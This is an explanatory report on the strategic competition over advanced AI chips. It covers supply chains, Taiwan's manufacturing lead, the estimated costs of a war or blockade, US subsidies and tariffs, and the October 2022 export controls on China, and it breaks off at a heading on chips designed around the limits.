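# Strategic competition over advanced AI chips and forecasts of AI's share of semiconductor demand

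## What AI chips are, who makes them, and how the chip market is counted

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does the arithmetic for training and running AI models. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia and the tensor processing units (TPUs) that Google designs for its own data centers. An AI chip has thousands of small units that multiply and add at the same time, while a laptop's main processor handles varied instructions a few at a time. This design suits AI because nearly all the work inside a model is multiplying large tables of numbers.

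Governments now treat these chips as strategic goods. The United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022, China is paying to build its own supply, and the factories that make the best ones are mostly in Taiwan. How much this matters depends partly on how many chips AI will need, and forecasters have disagreed widely about the number. AI semiconductors made up nearly a third of the world's $793 billion in chip sales in 2025, according to the market research firm Gartner (2026). By December 2026, the industry's forecasters expected total chip sales of $1.8 trillion for the year, as EconoTimes reported in *WSTS Sees Global Semiconductor Sales Near $2.6 Trillion in 2027* (2026).

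### From a design to a data center

Nvidia's Blackwell GPU, which reached customers around the end of 2024, depends on companies in at least four countries. Nvidia designs the chip but owns no chip factories. Gartner ranked it first among chip vendors in 2025, with $125.7 billion in sales, which was 15.8% of the world total and $53 billion more than second-place Samsung. Its American rivals are much smaller. AMD, which sells competing GPUs, had $32.5 billion in sales, and Broadcom, which helps Google and others turn their own designs into finished chips, had $34.3 billion. Neither sells only AI chips. American firms made 53.4% of the world's chip sales in 2025, according to *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (LaRocca, 2026), an article from the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the US trade group.

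Chipmaking starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 30 centimeters across. A lithography machine uses light to project the circuit pattern onto the wafer, and other machines etch the pattern into the surface and add new material. The factory repeats this for dozens of layers over several months. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells machines that use it. American and Japanese firms such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron supply most of the other important tools. Equipment sales reached $40.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 23% more than a year before, according to the industry association SEMI (2026).

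Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes Blackwell on a 4-nanometer (nm) process. TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. The 4 nm refers to a process node, or generation of chip manufacturing. A smaller number means a newer generation, with more transistors in the same area, but it no longer corresponds to any length on the chip. The newest node on the market in 2026 was 2 nm, and Intel and Samsung both had 2-nm chips out in the first quarter, ahead of TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Being early has done little for Samsung's foundry, which still has to raise its yield, the fraction of chips on each wafer that work, before it can win many orders.

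TSMC took 75% of foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 72% a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research. Samsung had 6% and SMIC, China's largest foundry, had 5%. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) put TSMC at 72.5% for the second quarter and noted that customers had booked all of its 5/4 nm and 3 nm capacity. Zeng (2026), of the research firm IDC, expected TSMC to have 44% in 2026 under a broader definition of foundry that includes companies like Intel that manufacture their own designs. TSMC's share of leading AI chips is probably higher than any of these figures, since Nvidia, AMD and Google all rely on it.

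A GPU computes faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) addresses this by stacking memory chips millimeters from the processor and running electrical connections vertically through the stack. The chips are DRAM, the memory every computer uses to hold the data it is working on. Blackwell has eight of these stacks. Three companies supply HBM. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts their market shares in the second quarter of 2026 at 50% for SK Hynix of South Korea, 33% for Samsung and 18% for the American firm Micron. A year earlier SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%, so leadership in HBM looks much easier to lose than leadership in foundry work. The Chinese memory maker CXMT had reached 10% of the whole DRAM market but did not appear in the HBM ranking.

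Advanced packaging then joins the processor to its memory. In TSMC's version, called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the processor and the HBM stacks sit side by side on a thin slab of silicon, whose fine wiring carries several terabytes of data a second between them. Zeng reported that TSMC had raised its capacity target for CoWoS to 125,000 wafers a month by March 2026, compared with 165,000 for its 3-nm process. A processor can't be used without both HBM and packaging, so the output of AI chips in any quarter depends on whichever input is scarcest, which may not be the processor. Deloitte's *2026 global semiconductor industry outlook* adds that the specialized skills for packaging are scarce in the United States and Europe, which limits how far either can make its supply independent of Asia.

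The finished package goes onto a circuit board and into a server. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron assemble most AI servers. Nvidia's standard Blackwell rack links 72 GPUs closely enough to work as one machine, and the largest data centers hold hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Most of the biggest buyers are American, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. All four use the chips themselves, and all but Meta also rent them to other companies by the hour.

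### Why the number of chips matters

AI researchers use a rule of thumb that training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 100,000 chips finish in two weeks and 10,000 chips take four and a half months. A developer with few chips must wait longer or train a smaller model. Chips also limit how much a model can be used after training. Running it takes about two operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes, so each chip can handle at most 500 tokens a second, shared among all users. Better algorithms and better chips reduce the time or number of chips needed, but they do so for every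 developer with access to them, so a developer with ten times the chips stays ahead.

Governments value that computing power for both military and economic reasons. When the US Commerce Department restricted AI chips in October 2022, it cited their use in designing weapons of mass destruction, speeding up military planning and logistics, building autonomous systems for electronic warfare and signals intelligence, and carrying out surveillance that serves human rights abuses. The economic reasons are growth and less dependence on foreign suppliers. Many governments consider leading accelerators critical to resilient supply chains and to "tech sovereignty", as Deloitte puts it, and some want domestic factories for the same reason.

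### Three ways to measure the chip market

The usual reference for the size of the chip market is World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), an industry body. Its 49 member companies submit their sales every month to regional agents, who anonymize the figures and add them up, according to TrendForce's *SIA Semiconductor Billings* (2024). Membership is open to companies that design and market chips, whether or not they own factories. Market researchers from these companies, which sell the chips being counted, meet every May and November to agree on the industry's standard forecast.

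Chip market totals include Nvidia's sale of a GPU but not the fee Nvidia paid TSMC to make it, because including both would count the same chip twice. The totals therefore credit a chip to the country of the company that sells it, which understates Taiwan's role in the industry. In SIA's *2024 Factbook* (2024), American companies had 50.2% of world chip sales in 2023 and Taiwanese companies had 7.0%, slightly less than Chinese companies.

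Different sources also report different growth rates for the same year. Gartner put 2025 growth at 21%, for a market of $793 billion. WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market grows 26% in 2025 to $796B* put it at 26.2%, for a market of $795.6 billion. The 2025 totals are nearly the same, but Gartner started from a higher figure for 2024. Different baselines alone can therefore produce a gap of five percentage points, which matters when comparing one firm's forecast with another's result.

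Theechip industry can be measured by revenue, by the number of chips sold, or by the area of silicon in them. For a long time, revenue and unit sales grew at similar rates. From 2001 to 2022, revenue rose 313% and unit sales 290%, according to SIA figures in EMSNow's *Despite Short-Term Cyclical Downturn, Global Semiconductor Market's Long-Term Outlook is Strong*, so the average price of a chip rose only about 6% in 21 years. Revenue has since grown much faster than unit sales. SIA's *Global Semiconductor Sales Increase 13.7 Percent to $468.8 Billion in 2018* reports that shipments first passed one trillion units that year, when revenue was $468.8 billion. In 2025 the industry sold about 1.05 trillion chips, according to Deloitte, at most 5% more than in 2018, while revenue was 70% higher.

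AI chips account for much of the gap. Deloitte expected them to bring in roughly half of the industry's revenue in 2026, from fewer than 20 million chips. Twenty million is about 0.002% of the industry's trillion units a year (Deloitte gives 0.2%, which is inconsistent with its own figures).

Silicon area comes closest to measuring what factories physically produce, and it has also grown slowly. Companies that sell silicon wafers can therefore have a mediocre year during an AI boom in dollar sales of chips. Deloitte cites an estimated 5.4% rise in wafer shipments for 2025, when WSTS's sales total rose 26%. In 2024, sales rose by about a fifth, while SEMI's *Worldwide Silicon Wafer Shipments and Revenue Start Recovery in Late 2024* described weak demand in the high-volume parts of the market and customers still working through their stocks.

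Revenue per chip can rise because buyers move to more capable and more expensive chips, as they did when they turned to GPUs, or because the price of the same chip goes up. In memory, the rise in 2026 is mostly due to higher prices for the same chips. Memory makers moved production lines from conventional DRAM to HBM, which created a shortage of conventional DRAM and sharply raised its price. In March 2026, S&P Global (2026) reported that analysts expected SK Hynix's average price for conventional DRAM to rise 265% over the year and its revenue from it to rise 362%, to $147 billion. These forecasts imply that the quantity sold would grow by about 27%, and that the same memory would have brought in around $40 billion at the old price. For DRAM across the whole market, Gartner (2026) forecast in April that prices would rise 125%.

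Claims about AI's share of the chip market depend a great deal on how forecasters count memory that AI demand has made more expensive. Deloitte gives the example of a popular memory configuration that cost $250 in October 2025 and was heading for $700 by March 2026. Much of that memory ends up in ordinary PCs, so a forecaster can defend either counting the extra revenue as AI revenue or leaving it out.

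### The chip cycle

Demand for chips can change within a quarter, but a new factory takes about two to four years to build and equip. When demand jumps, supply can hardly respond at first, and prices rise. Buyers who fear running out then order early and in larger quantities than they need, which makes the shortage look worse than it is. TrendForce saw this in the second quarter of 2026, when makers of TVs, PCs and notebooks were buying ahead and tightening capacity even on older process nodes. Several chipmakers respond to the high prices by building factories at once. These open at about the same time, sometimes after the extra orders have stopped, and the shortage becomes a glut. Prices fall and investment stops, so there are again too few factories when demand next rises.

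Data on wafers fit this account. The number of wafers that factories started fell 4.7% in 2019 and rose 19.0% in 2021, according to Electronics Media, while installed capacity grew between 4.0% and 8.5% a year from 2016 to 2021. TechInsights' *Cyclical History of the Semiconductor Industry* says the trigger is "invariably on the demand side". Hutcheson, in *The Case for a Mild Slowing in 2023*, counted 13 downturns since 1963, an average of one every four and a half years. Futurum's *The $1 Trillion Semiconductor Market* (2025) says cycles last three to four years, with annual growth swinging as far as 20% in either direction.

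The table lists WSTS's totals for a selection of years, mostly peaks and troughs.

| Year | World chip sales ($ billion) | Change on the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 144 | +42% |
| 1996 | 132 | −9% |
| 1998 | 126 | −8% |
| 2000 | 204 | +37% |
| 2001 | 139 | −32% |
| 2009 | 226 | −9% |
| 2010 | 298 | +32% |
| 2018 | 469 | +14% |
| 2019 | 412 | −12% |
| 2021 | 556 | +26% |
| 2022 | 574 | +3% |
| 2023 | 527 | −8% |
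| 2024 | 631 | +20% |
| 2025 | 796 | +26% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 1,803 | +127% |

The industry is known to be cyclical, but its turns have still been hard to predict. Forecasts for 2023 ranged from a small dip to a fall of more than 20%. Hutcheson expected the small dip, but sales fell 8.2%, according to SIA's *Global Semiconductor Sales Decrease 8.2% in 2023; Market Rebounds Late in Year* (2024). Futurum underestimated growth in 2025. In May of that year, its most optimistic scenario was growth of 22.6%, but sales grew 26.2%.

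No other year in the table resembles 2026. The closest precedent for a long run of fast growth is 1993 to 1995, the last time sales rose by 20% or more three years in a row, according to TechInsights' *The Semiconductor Industry's Trillion-Dollar Milestone*. Sales fell the year after. This is weak evidence about 2027, because it is a single case and the PC boom of the 1990s had different customers and financing. New capacity is probably a better guide. Deloitte described memory makers as wary of overbuilding and put the planned rise in DRAM capital expenditure for 2026 at 14%. According to Counterpoint Research, DRAM revenue in the second quarter was 385% higher than a year earlier. If memory makers stay cautious, the shortage will last longer and the later glut will be smaller. Deloitte suspected they might not, because high prices could tempt them to spend more.

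Deloitte judges that if AI demand dropped, most chip factories would stay busy even as the industry's revenue fell, because AI processors take up so little factory capacity. Makers of memory and packaging would be more exposed. Memory makers would lose HBM orders, and they could also move the lines they had switched to HBM back to ordinary DRAM. Prices would then fall, reversing the rise that contributed so much to revenue in 2026.

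## Taiwan's lead in advanced manufacturing and the attempts to spread it

A drop in AI demand would hurt chipmakers, but governments worry more about a loss of supply. Factories in Taiwan make most of the chips that AI runs on, and China claims the island as its territory.

Estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chip production range from 62% to 97%. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in January 2026 that Taiwan makes 97% of the world's high-end chips. *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored* (Mickle, New York Times) puts the figure at 90%. The Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?* gives 92% for logic chips (the kind that compute) at 10 nm and below. Bloomberg Economics (2026) gives 62% for the most advanced logic chips, based on factory capacity in 2024. Different dates and definitions probably explain most of the gap. A capacity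 figure also includes all of Intel's and Samsung's factories, even when few outside customers want to use them.

For AI chips alone, the share is probably near the top of this range. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in October 2026 that almost every AI company works with TSMC. The main exception is China's Huawei, which US export controls bar from using TSMC's factories. 郑 (2026) reports in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* that high-performance computing, the category that includes AI, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Processes of 7 nm and below made up 79% of its wafer revenue.

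TSMC has pulled further ahead while governments have tried to spread production. Its share of foundry revenue rose from 65% in the second quarter of 2024 to 75% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research. These figures include TSMC's plants abroad, so they slightly overstate Taiwan's share.

### Why the lead is hard to copy

The first obstacle is getting a high yield. Defects land on a wafer more or less at random, so in the simplest model the yield is e^(−AD), where A is the chip's area in square centimeters and D is the number of defects per square centimeter. A phone processor of 1 cm² yields 90% at 0.1 defects per cm² and 74% at 0.3. Each of the two processor dies in Nvidia's Blackwell covers about 8 cm², so the same defect rates give yields of 45% and 9%. Real yields are higher because designers include spare circuits and switch off faulty ones. Even so, a foundry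 with three times TSMC's defect rate could make money on phone chips but would struggle to sell large AI chips.

Engineers lower the defect rate by tracing faults on wafers they have already processed. The foundry with the most orders therefore learns fastest, and its better yields bring in more orders. Counterpoint Research named improving yield as the main task for Samsung's 2-nm process in the third quarter of 2025 and again a year later.

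Customers also have to trust a foundry before they commit to it, because they design each chip around one foundry's process and moving a design can take more than a year. If the foundry's yield is lower than expected, the customer may miss a product generation. TSMC has the further advantage of selling no chips of its own, while Intel and Samsung compete with some of the companies whose orders they want.

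TSMC's suppliers of chemicals, tool parts and packaging are close to its factories, and many of its engineers have spent their careers there. Taiwan built up this industry over 50 years. Executives told Mickle that chips from American plants cost over 25% more because materials, labor and permits are more expensive.

A challenger would also need a great deal of money. TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on capital investment in 2026 alone, more than the CHIPS Act, the main US subsidy law, provides in total. It can afford this because of its large sales, which were $122.5 billion in 2025, against $12.6 billion for Samsung's foundry, according to TrendForce figures in Focus Taiwan. Walters, in *Losing Taiwan Semiconductor Would Devastate US Economy*, adds that new plants need firm demand, and that Washington can't just hope it will appear.

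### What a war or blockade would cost

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world $10.6 trillion in its first year. The table gives its estimates of lost GDP for a war and for a blockade without a war.

| Economy | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| World | −9.6% | −5.3% |
| Taiwan | −40% | −12.5% |
| China | −11% | −8.9% |
| United States | −6.6% | −3.2% |

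In a war, South Korea (−23%) and Japan (−14.7%) would lose more than either of the two powers because they depend on the electronics trade and on shipping lanes near the fighting. Taiwan's 40% loss is an assumption based on other modern wars, not a result of the model.

The blockade estimate starts from the loss of 62% of the most advanced logic chips and 31% of older kinds. The model cuts the output of industries that use chips by about the same proportions, 60% for smartphones and similar electronics and 30% for cars and home electronics. It also adds 50% tariffs between the United States and China and a moderate financial shock. In the war scenario China also stops exporting its own older chips, US-Chinese trade falls to zero, and the fighting disrupts ports across East Asia. Production outside China then drops by 75% in advanced electronics and 65% in other chip-using industries.

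The estimates depend most on the assumption that output falls in proportion to chip supply. Output could fall less if manufacturers saved scarce chips for their most valuable products or drew on inventories. It could fall more because a car that lacks one cheap controller can't leave the factory. If every chip-dependent industry stopped completely, the war would cost the world more than 15% of GDP. Both scenarios last a full year, although Bloomberg Economics thinks a war of a few months is plausible and expects a blockade to end much sooner. Losses could also be larger than estimated, because the estimates leave out a Chinese ban on exports of critical minerals and may understate how far AI stocks would fall.

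Other estimates differ widely. A confidential 2022 report by the consulting firm McKinsey for the Semiconductor Industry Association, obtained by Mickle, estimated that losing Taiwan's chips would cut US output by 11% and Chinese output by 16%. The US figure is higher than Bloomberg Economics' estimate for a war. The research firm Rhodium Group estimated that a year-long blockade would cost chip-using industries about $1.6 trillion, which the Stimson Center calls conservative. Bloomberg Economics' estimate of 5.3% of world GDP is nearly $6 trillion, but it includes effects on other industries, trade and markets. The sources also disagree about how long chip inventories would last. McKinsey thought many large US technology companies could operate for several months, while Bloomberg Economics expects inventories to run out within weeks. These estimates are good enough to show a loss in the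 trillions of dollars, but probably not to choose between policies that differ by a few billion.

Most of the modeled damage comes from phones, cars and machinery. AI contributes mainly through the stock market, where TSMC's ten largest customers were worth $14 trillion. An Arizona plant that makes Nvidia's processors would not help a carmaker short of 28-nm controllers. Bloomberg Economics considers a war and a full blockade unlikely. It expects tensions to keep rising without reaching a crisis, at a cost of 0.2% of world GDP.

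### Security of supply and competitiveness

Politicians usually defend chip policy by citing two aims. Security of supply means that a country's users can still get chips if Taiwan can't ship them. Industrial competitiveness means that the country's own companies lead their markets and make money. A TSMC plant in Arizona improves security of supply, but the technology and the profits stay with a Taiwanese company, and Intel faces a stronger competitor in the United States.

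Stockpiling chips is an even clearer example of a policy that improves security without improving competitiveness. In 2023 the Hoover Institution's *Conclusion and Discussion of Recommendations* proposed that the Pentagon buy years' worth of the chips its weapons need, and that companies get a 25% tax credit on chip inventories beyond 45 days of use. Stockpiling would suit carmakers, whose chips are cheap and stay in production for years. It would suit AI developers much less, because an AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and a better one comes out within a year or two.

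### The CHIPS Act, Arizona and Intel

The CHIPS Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022, provided about $50 billion in subsidies, and manufacturers responded quickly. According to Mickle, TSMC committed more than $50 billion to a second and third plant in Arizona, Samsung pledged $45 billion for two in Texas, and Intel promised up to $100 billion for a site in Ohio. The Commerce Department expected these plants to give the United States a fifth of the world's advanced chip production by 2030.

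Finding customers was much harder. The subsidies made factories cheaper to build, but the chips still cost more and were a generation behind Taiwan's. In July 2023 the heads of the CIA and national intelligence briefed the chief executives of Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm on China's plans, but the companies placed no significant new orders. Intel and Samsung lacked the committed customers that their grant contracts required for their new plants, and the government cut their grants by a combined $2.3 billion.

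TSMC's investment has grown much faster than the law's drafters planned. It raised its original $65 billion by $100 billion in March 2025 and by another $100 billion in July 2026, for a total of $265 billion and 12 facilities, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). Tariff threats probably explain more of the increase than subsidies do. Mickle reports that Wei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed in early 2025 that Nvidia would buy more chips from Arizona, which solved TSMC's demand problem and might spare Nvidia the tariffs.

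By late 2026 these efforts had produced some results, but they were small relative to the sums involved. The first Arizona plant had made its first Blackwell processor by October 2025. 张 reports in *台积电法说会*, from TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, that the company had finished building the second plant and was installing equipment, with production due in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned. Over the next few years TSMC plans 13 advanced manufacturing and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad.

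Taiwan also keeps the newest technology. Its government has an unofficial rule that TSMC must introduce each new node on the island first. TSMC began mass production at 2 nm there in late 2025 and expects its next major node, A14, to follow in 2028. TSMC's second Arizona plant will start with 3 nm, which the company has produced in Taiwan since the end of 2022.

Intel is the only American company that makes leading-edge logic chips, and it was in trouble by 2025. In January its executives told Howard Lutnick, the incoming commerce secretary, that splitting off its factories would take $50 billion to $70 billion. In August the government took about 10% of the company in exchange for $8.9 billion. Intel was already due to receive this money under the CHIPS Act, so the deal mainly freed it from the conditions attached. Nvidia then invested $5 billion, and Apple began evaluating Intel's manufacturing.

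Outside orders have been slow to appear in the figures. Intel was not among the ten largest foundries in the third quarter of 2025, and despite reports of orders from Apple and Nvidia, the newsletter writer marklapedus expected its foundry business to keep losing money in *TSMC Gains Foundry Share But Others Lose Ground*. A year later, Counterpoint Research's foundry table had no separate line for Intel. The stake preserved a possible second source, which has some security value, but there is little evidence so far that it made Intel competitive.

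### Tariffs and the agreement with Taiwan

President Trump preferred tariffs to subsidies. In January 2026 he imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips under Section 232, a law that lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds. The tariff covers only logic chips within set ranges of performance and memory bandwidth. It also has seven exceptions, including one for chips going to American data centers (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*).

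That exception covers most of the imports the tariff would otherwise apply to. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the United States almost free of the tariff in the first half of 2026. Without the exception, importers would have owed up to $36 billion at the 25% rate.

A tariff on data center chips would set security against competitiveness. It would give Nvidia and its customers a reason to buy from American plants, which helps security once those plants exist. Until then, it would mostly make AI computing more expensive in the United States than elsewhere. *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that this would weaken the technology industries on which national security also depends. The Computer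 and Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Amazon and Google, estimated that ending the exception for data center chips would cost the economy $90 billion a year and 243,000 jobs. Its members would pay much of the tariff, so the estimate deserves some caution, but it is hard to dispute that ending the exception would hurt the economy. The administration has so far put competitiveness first. The Commerce Department's review of the exception was due on July 1, but the department had not published one by late August.

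The threat of a broader tariff may have achieved more than the tariff itself. In September 2025 Lutnick told chip executives that companies would have to buy half their chips from American plants or pay a 100% tariff. Under the trade agreement that followed in January 2026, Taiwanese companies promised another $150 billion of US investment and Taiwan's government promised $250 billion in credit guarantees, according to Mickle. In return, Taiwanese chip companies that plan to produce in the United States avoid some tariffs. In June, Taiwan was still asking Washington to settle its companies' tariff-free quotas before any broad chip tariff began, and its vice premier said of that tariff, "the later the better", according to CNA's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026).

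In a September interview summarized in The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026), Lutnick repeated that companies that produce in the United States would pay no tariffs and that the rest should expect them. He gave no rate or date. When the administration proposed new tariffs on 14 trading partners in November, it left out chips because Section 232 already covers them, according to 안 (2026) of the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times. The Thai news site RYT9 reports that Taiwan said it expected its general tariff rate to stay at the agreed 15%.

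### Europe and Japan

The European Union's Chips Act took effect in September 2023. Its goals were to mobilize €43 billion of public and private money and to double Europe's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030. In 2025 the EU's Court of Auditors judged that the EU was very unlikely to meet the production target, citing a European Commission forecast of 11.7%. Intel canceled a €30 billion plant in Magdeburg the same year. TSMC and three European partners went ahead with a plant in Dresden, for which Germany approved €5 billion. The Dresden plant will make chips of 12 nm and above for carmakers and other industry, with production planned for late 2027.

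Japan has funded both a plant for older generations of chips and an attempt to make the most advanced ones. TSMC's plant in Kumamoto opened in February 2024 with up to ¥476 billion from the government, and supplies Japanese industry with chips of 12 to 28 nm. Rapidus, which eight Japanese firms founded in 2022, is much riskier. It plans to mass-produce 2-nm chips in 2027, although Japan's most advanced logic factories had previously stopped at around 40 nm. The government had committed about ¥1.7 trillion to Rapidus by 2025. Even if the company meets its 2027 target, it will have to win customers from TSMC.

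Neither the European plants nor the first Kumamoto plant can make leading AI chips. But they address the shortage of older chips that accounts for much of the modeled damage from a blockade, so they are arguably a better investment in security than their modest technology suggests.

### The case against subsidies

Higher production costs, the first objection critics raise to these programs, matter less for AI chips than they appear to. Nvidia keeps roughly three-quarters of its revenue after production costs, so a 25% rise in all of those costs would equal about 6% of a GPU's price. TSMC says its overseas plants will reduce its margins for years, but its gross margin was still 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026. Makers of cheap chips for cars have much less margin to absorb higher costs.

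Another objection is that other countries are building plants too, so the U.S. share of world production may barely rise. Mickle reports that SEMI expects the United States to spend $200 billion on chip plants through 2030 and expand its capacity by half, but still have only 10% of world production, about the same as in 2020. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2025) projected a higher share, at least 14% by 2032 and nearly 30% for the most advanced chips, if companies carried out every announced plan. World share is a poor measure of security, though. In a blockade, the United States would need domestic plants to cover essential needs, and a 50% expansion helps with that whatever other countries build. The new leading-edge capacity is also unlikely to sit idle soon. Wei said in October that demand was still well ahead of supply and that he couldn't tell whether the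 gap would narrow.

Packaging is a more serious problem. The United States had less than 3% of the world's capacity for assembling, packaging and testing chips, according to ITIF, and the Blackwell processors made in Arizona had to go to Taiwan for packaging. A blockade would have prevented that, leaving them useless as AI chips. TSMC's 12 planned facilities include packaging plants, and SK Hynix broke ground in August 2026 on a $4 billion HBM packaging plant in Indiana (황, 2026, *美 상무장관 "미국서 만들면 관세 없다"⋯반도체 관세 준비*). Most of the security benefit for AI will not come until such plants open.

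Supporters see the extra cost as insurance. US output is about $30 trillion a year, so a 3.2% loss from a blockade would be about $1 trillion. If the chance of a blockade is 1% a year, the expected loss is $10 billion a year. The CHIPS Act's $50 billion, spread over 20 years, comes to $2.5 billion a year, so the spending breaks even if the new plants prevent a quarter of the loss. At a 3% chance, they would need to prevent only a twelfth. Nobody knows the probability, and this rough calculation ignores interest and the higher price of the chips.

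Another worry is that spreading production could make a war more likely, because the United States might be less willing to defend Taiwan if it needed the island's factories less. An earlier Bloomberg Economics study, *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*, describes the enormous cost of a crisis as a strong reason for all sides to avoid one. But economic cost may not deter China much. Chip executives argued in 2021 that an invasion would damage China's own economy. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, answered them in February 2022, after Russia had invaded Ukraine despite the great cost to itself.

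## The US export controls of October 2022

Losing Taiwan's chips would hurt the United States, but American officials also worry about China getting too many of them. On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, restricted China's access to the best AI chips and the equipment for making them. BIS tightened the restrictions in October 2023 and December 2024.

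### The government's reasons

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the controls on military grounds. The first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), describes Chinese supercomputers that improve calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. China's National University of Defense Technology had built two of its supercomputers with American processors, and BIS believed they were being used for nuclear weapons work. The rule also cites a US intelligence assessment that China intended to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade.

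The argument about AI is that more chips let a developer train a more capable model, and that a more capable model helps the military. In its 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) listed uses of such models that it feared, including automatic target recognition, guidance for hypersonic weapons and cyberattacks. The link between chips and capability follows from the arithmetic of training, but the military benefit is harder to show from public evidence. One commenter on the 2022 rule said that China's weapons mostly use older chips, which China makes itself. BIS accepted that this might be true of some weapons but replied that the most advanced ones, and the supercomputers that help design them, need advanced chips.

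The controls apply to all buyers in China, including online retailers and universities. BIS cited military-civil fusion as the reason, a Chinese policy of removing barriers between the armed forces and civilian research and industry. BIS argued that, under this policy, an exporter can't reliably tell which exports will stay in civilian use.

Three weeks before the rule, Sullivan (2022) announced a broader change of aim in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. He said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", staying a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

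This change affects whether the export limits rise over time. A government that wants to stay two generations ahead raises its limits whenever its own chips improve, while one that wants the largest possible lead can leave them fixed and let the gap grow. The main limit in the 2022 rule is set just below the computing power of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. By the same measure, Nvidia's Blackwell B200 has about seven and a half times the permitted computing power.

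Sullivan's aim is also wider than the one BIS gave. A lead "as large as possible" would include civilian AI, while BIS insisted that it had designed the controls to protect national security, not American trade. The same rule serves both aims because it does not distinguish between civilian and military buyers.

### What the 2022 rule covered

The rule required a license to export to China any chip that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and that scored 4,800 or more on a measure of computing power. The score is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A computer containing such a chip also needed a license. BIS reviewed most applications with a "presumption of denial", meaning it would normally refuse them.

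Chips below these limits still needed a license if the exporter knew they were going into a Chinese supercomputer. The rule defined a supercomputer as a system capable of at least 100 petaflops (10¹⁷ operations a second) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. BIS later explained that it meant machines with thousands of processor cores in one place, not computers linked over the internet across long distances.

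Restricting chips alone would have left China free to buy the machines to make its own chips. BIS therefore listed particular tools, such as equipment that fills openings narrower than 40 nm with tungsten or cobalt without leaving gaps. It also required a license to send any item under US export rules, however ordinary, to a Chinese plant making logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below, DRAM at 18 nm and below, or flash memory with 128 or more layers. BIS reviewed license applications case by case for plants in China owned by American or allied companies, which mattered to Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC. According to *Collateral Damage*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the strategy relies on American leadership in chip design and manufacturing equipment.

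The restrictions on people were more unusual. American citizens, permanent residents and companies needed a license to help a Chinese plant develop or make advanced chips, even if the products involved had no American content. The rule covered shipping and servicing equipment, but BIS later specified that it did not cover clerical work. When one commenter predicted that some engineers would give up US citizenship to keep their jobs in China, BIS replied that those engineers shouldn't assume they could come back.

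The restrictions on tools took effect the day BIS released the rule, and those on people and chips followed within two weeks. Companies complained about the lack of notice, and BIS answered that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and parts.

### Why US rules apply to a chip made in Taiwan

An Nvidia GPU can travel from a factory in Taiwan to a data center in China without entering the United States. BIS claims authority over it through the foreign direct product rule, which treats some foreign-made goods as subject to US export law because of how they were made.

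The test for AI chips has three parts. The chip must reach the performance limits. It must be the direct product of certain American technology or software, or be made in a plant whose major equipment is such a product. The seller must also know that the chip is going to China or into a product bound for China. TSMC's chips meet the second condition because its factories use machines from Applied Materials and Lam Research and its customers design their chips with American software. TSMC therefore needs a US license to send a sufficiently powerful chip to China, whether the designer is Nvidia or a Chinese company.

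BIS applied a broader version to 28 Chinese organizations, including seven national supercomputing centers and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek. It explained that many supercomputer parts use American technology but are made outside the United States, so an ordinary export ban would not cover them.

The US government has limited direct power over a company in Taiwan, but it can stop American firms from selling to that company. A foundry that lost its supply of American machines, spare parts and maintenance could not make advanced chips for long. This threat works only while American technology is hard to replace. Some commenters warned that foreign manufacturers would start designing their products without it. BIS declined to narrow the rule but said it would watch for signs of this.

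### Chips designed around the limits

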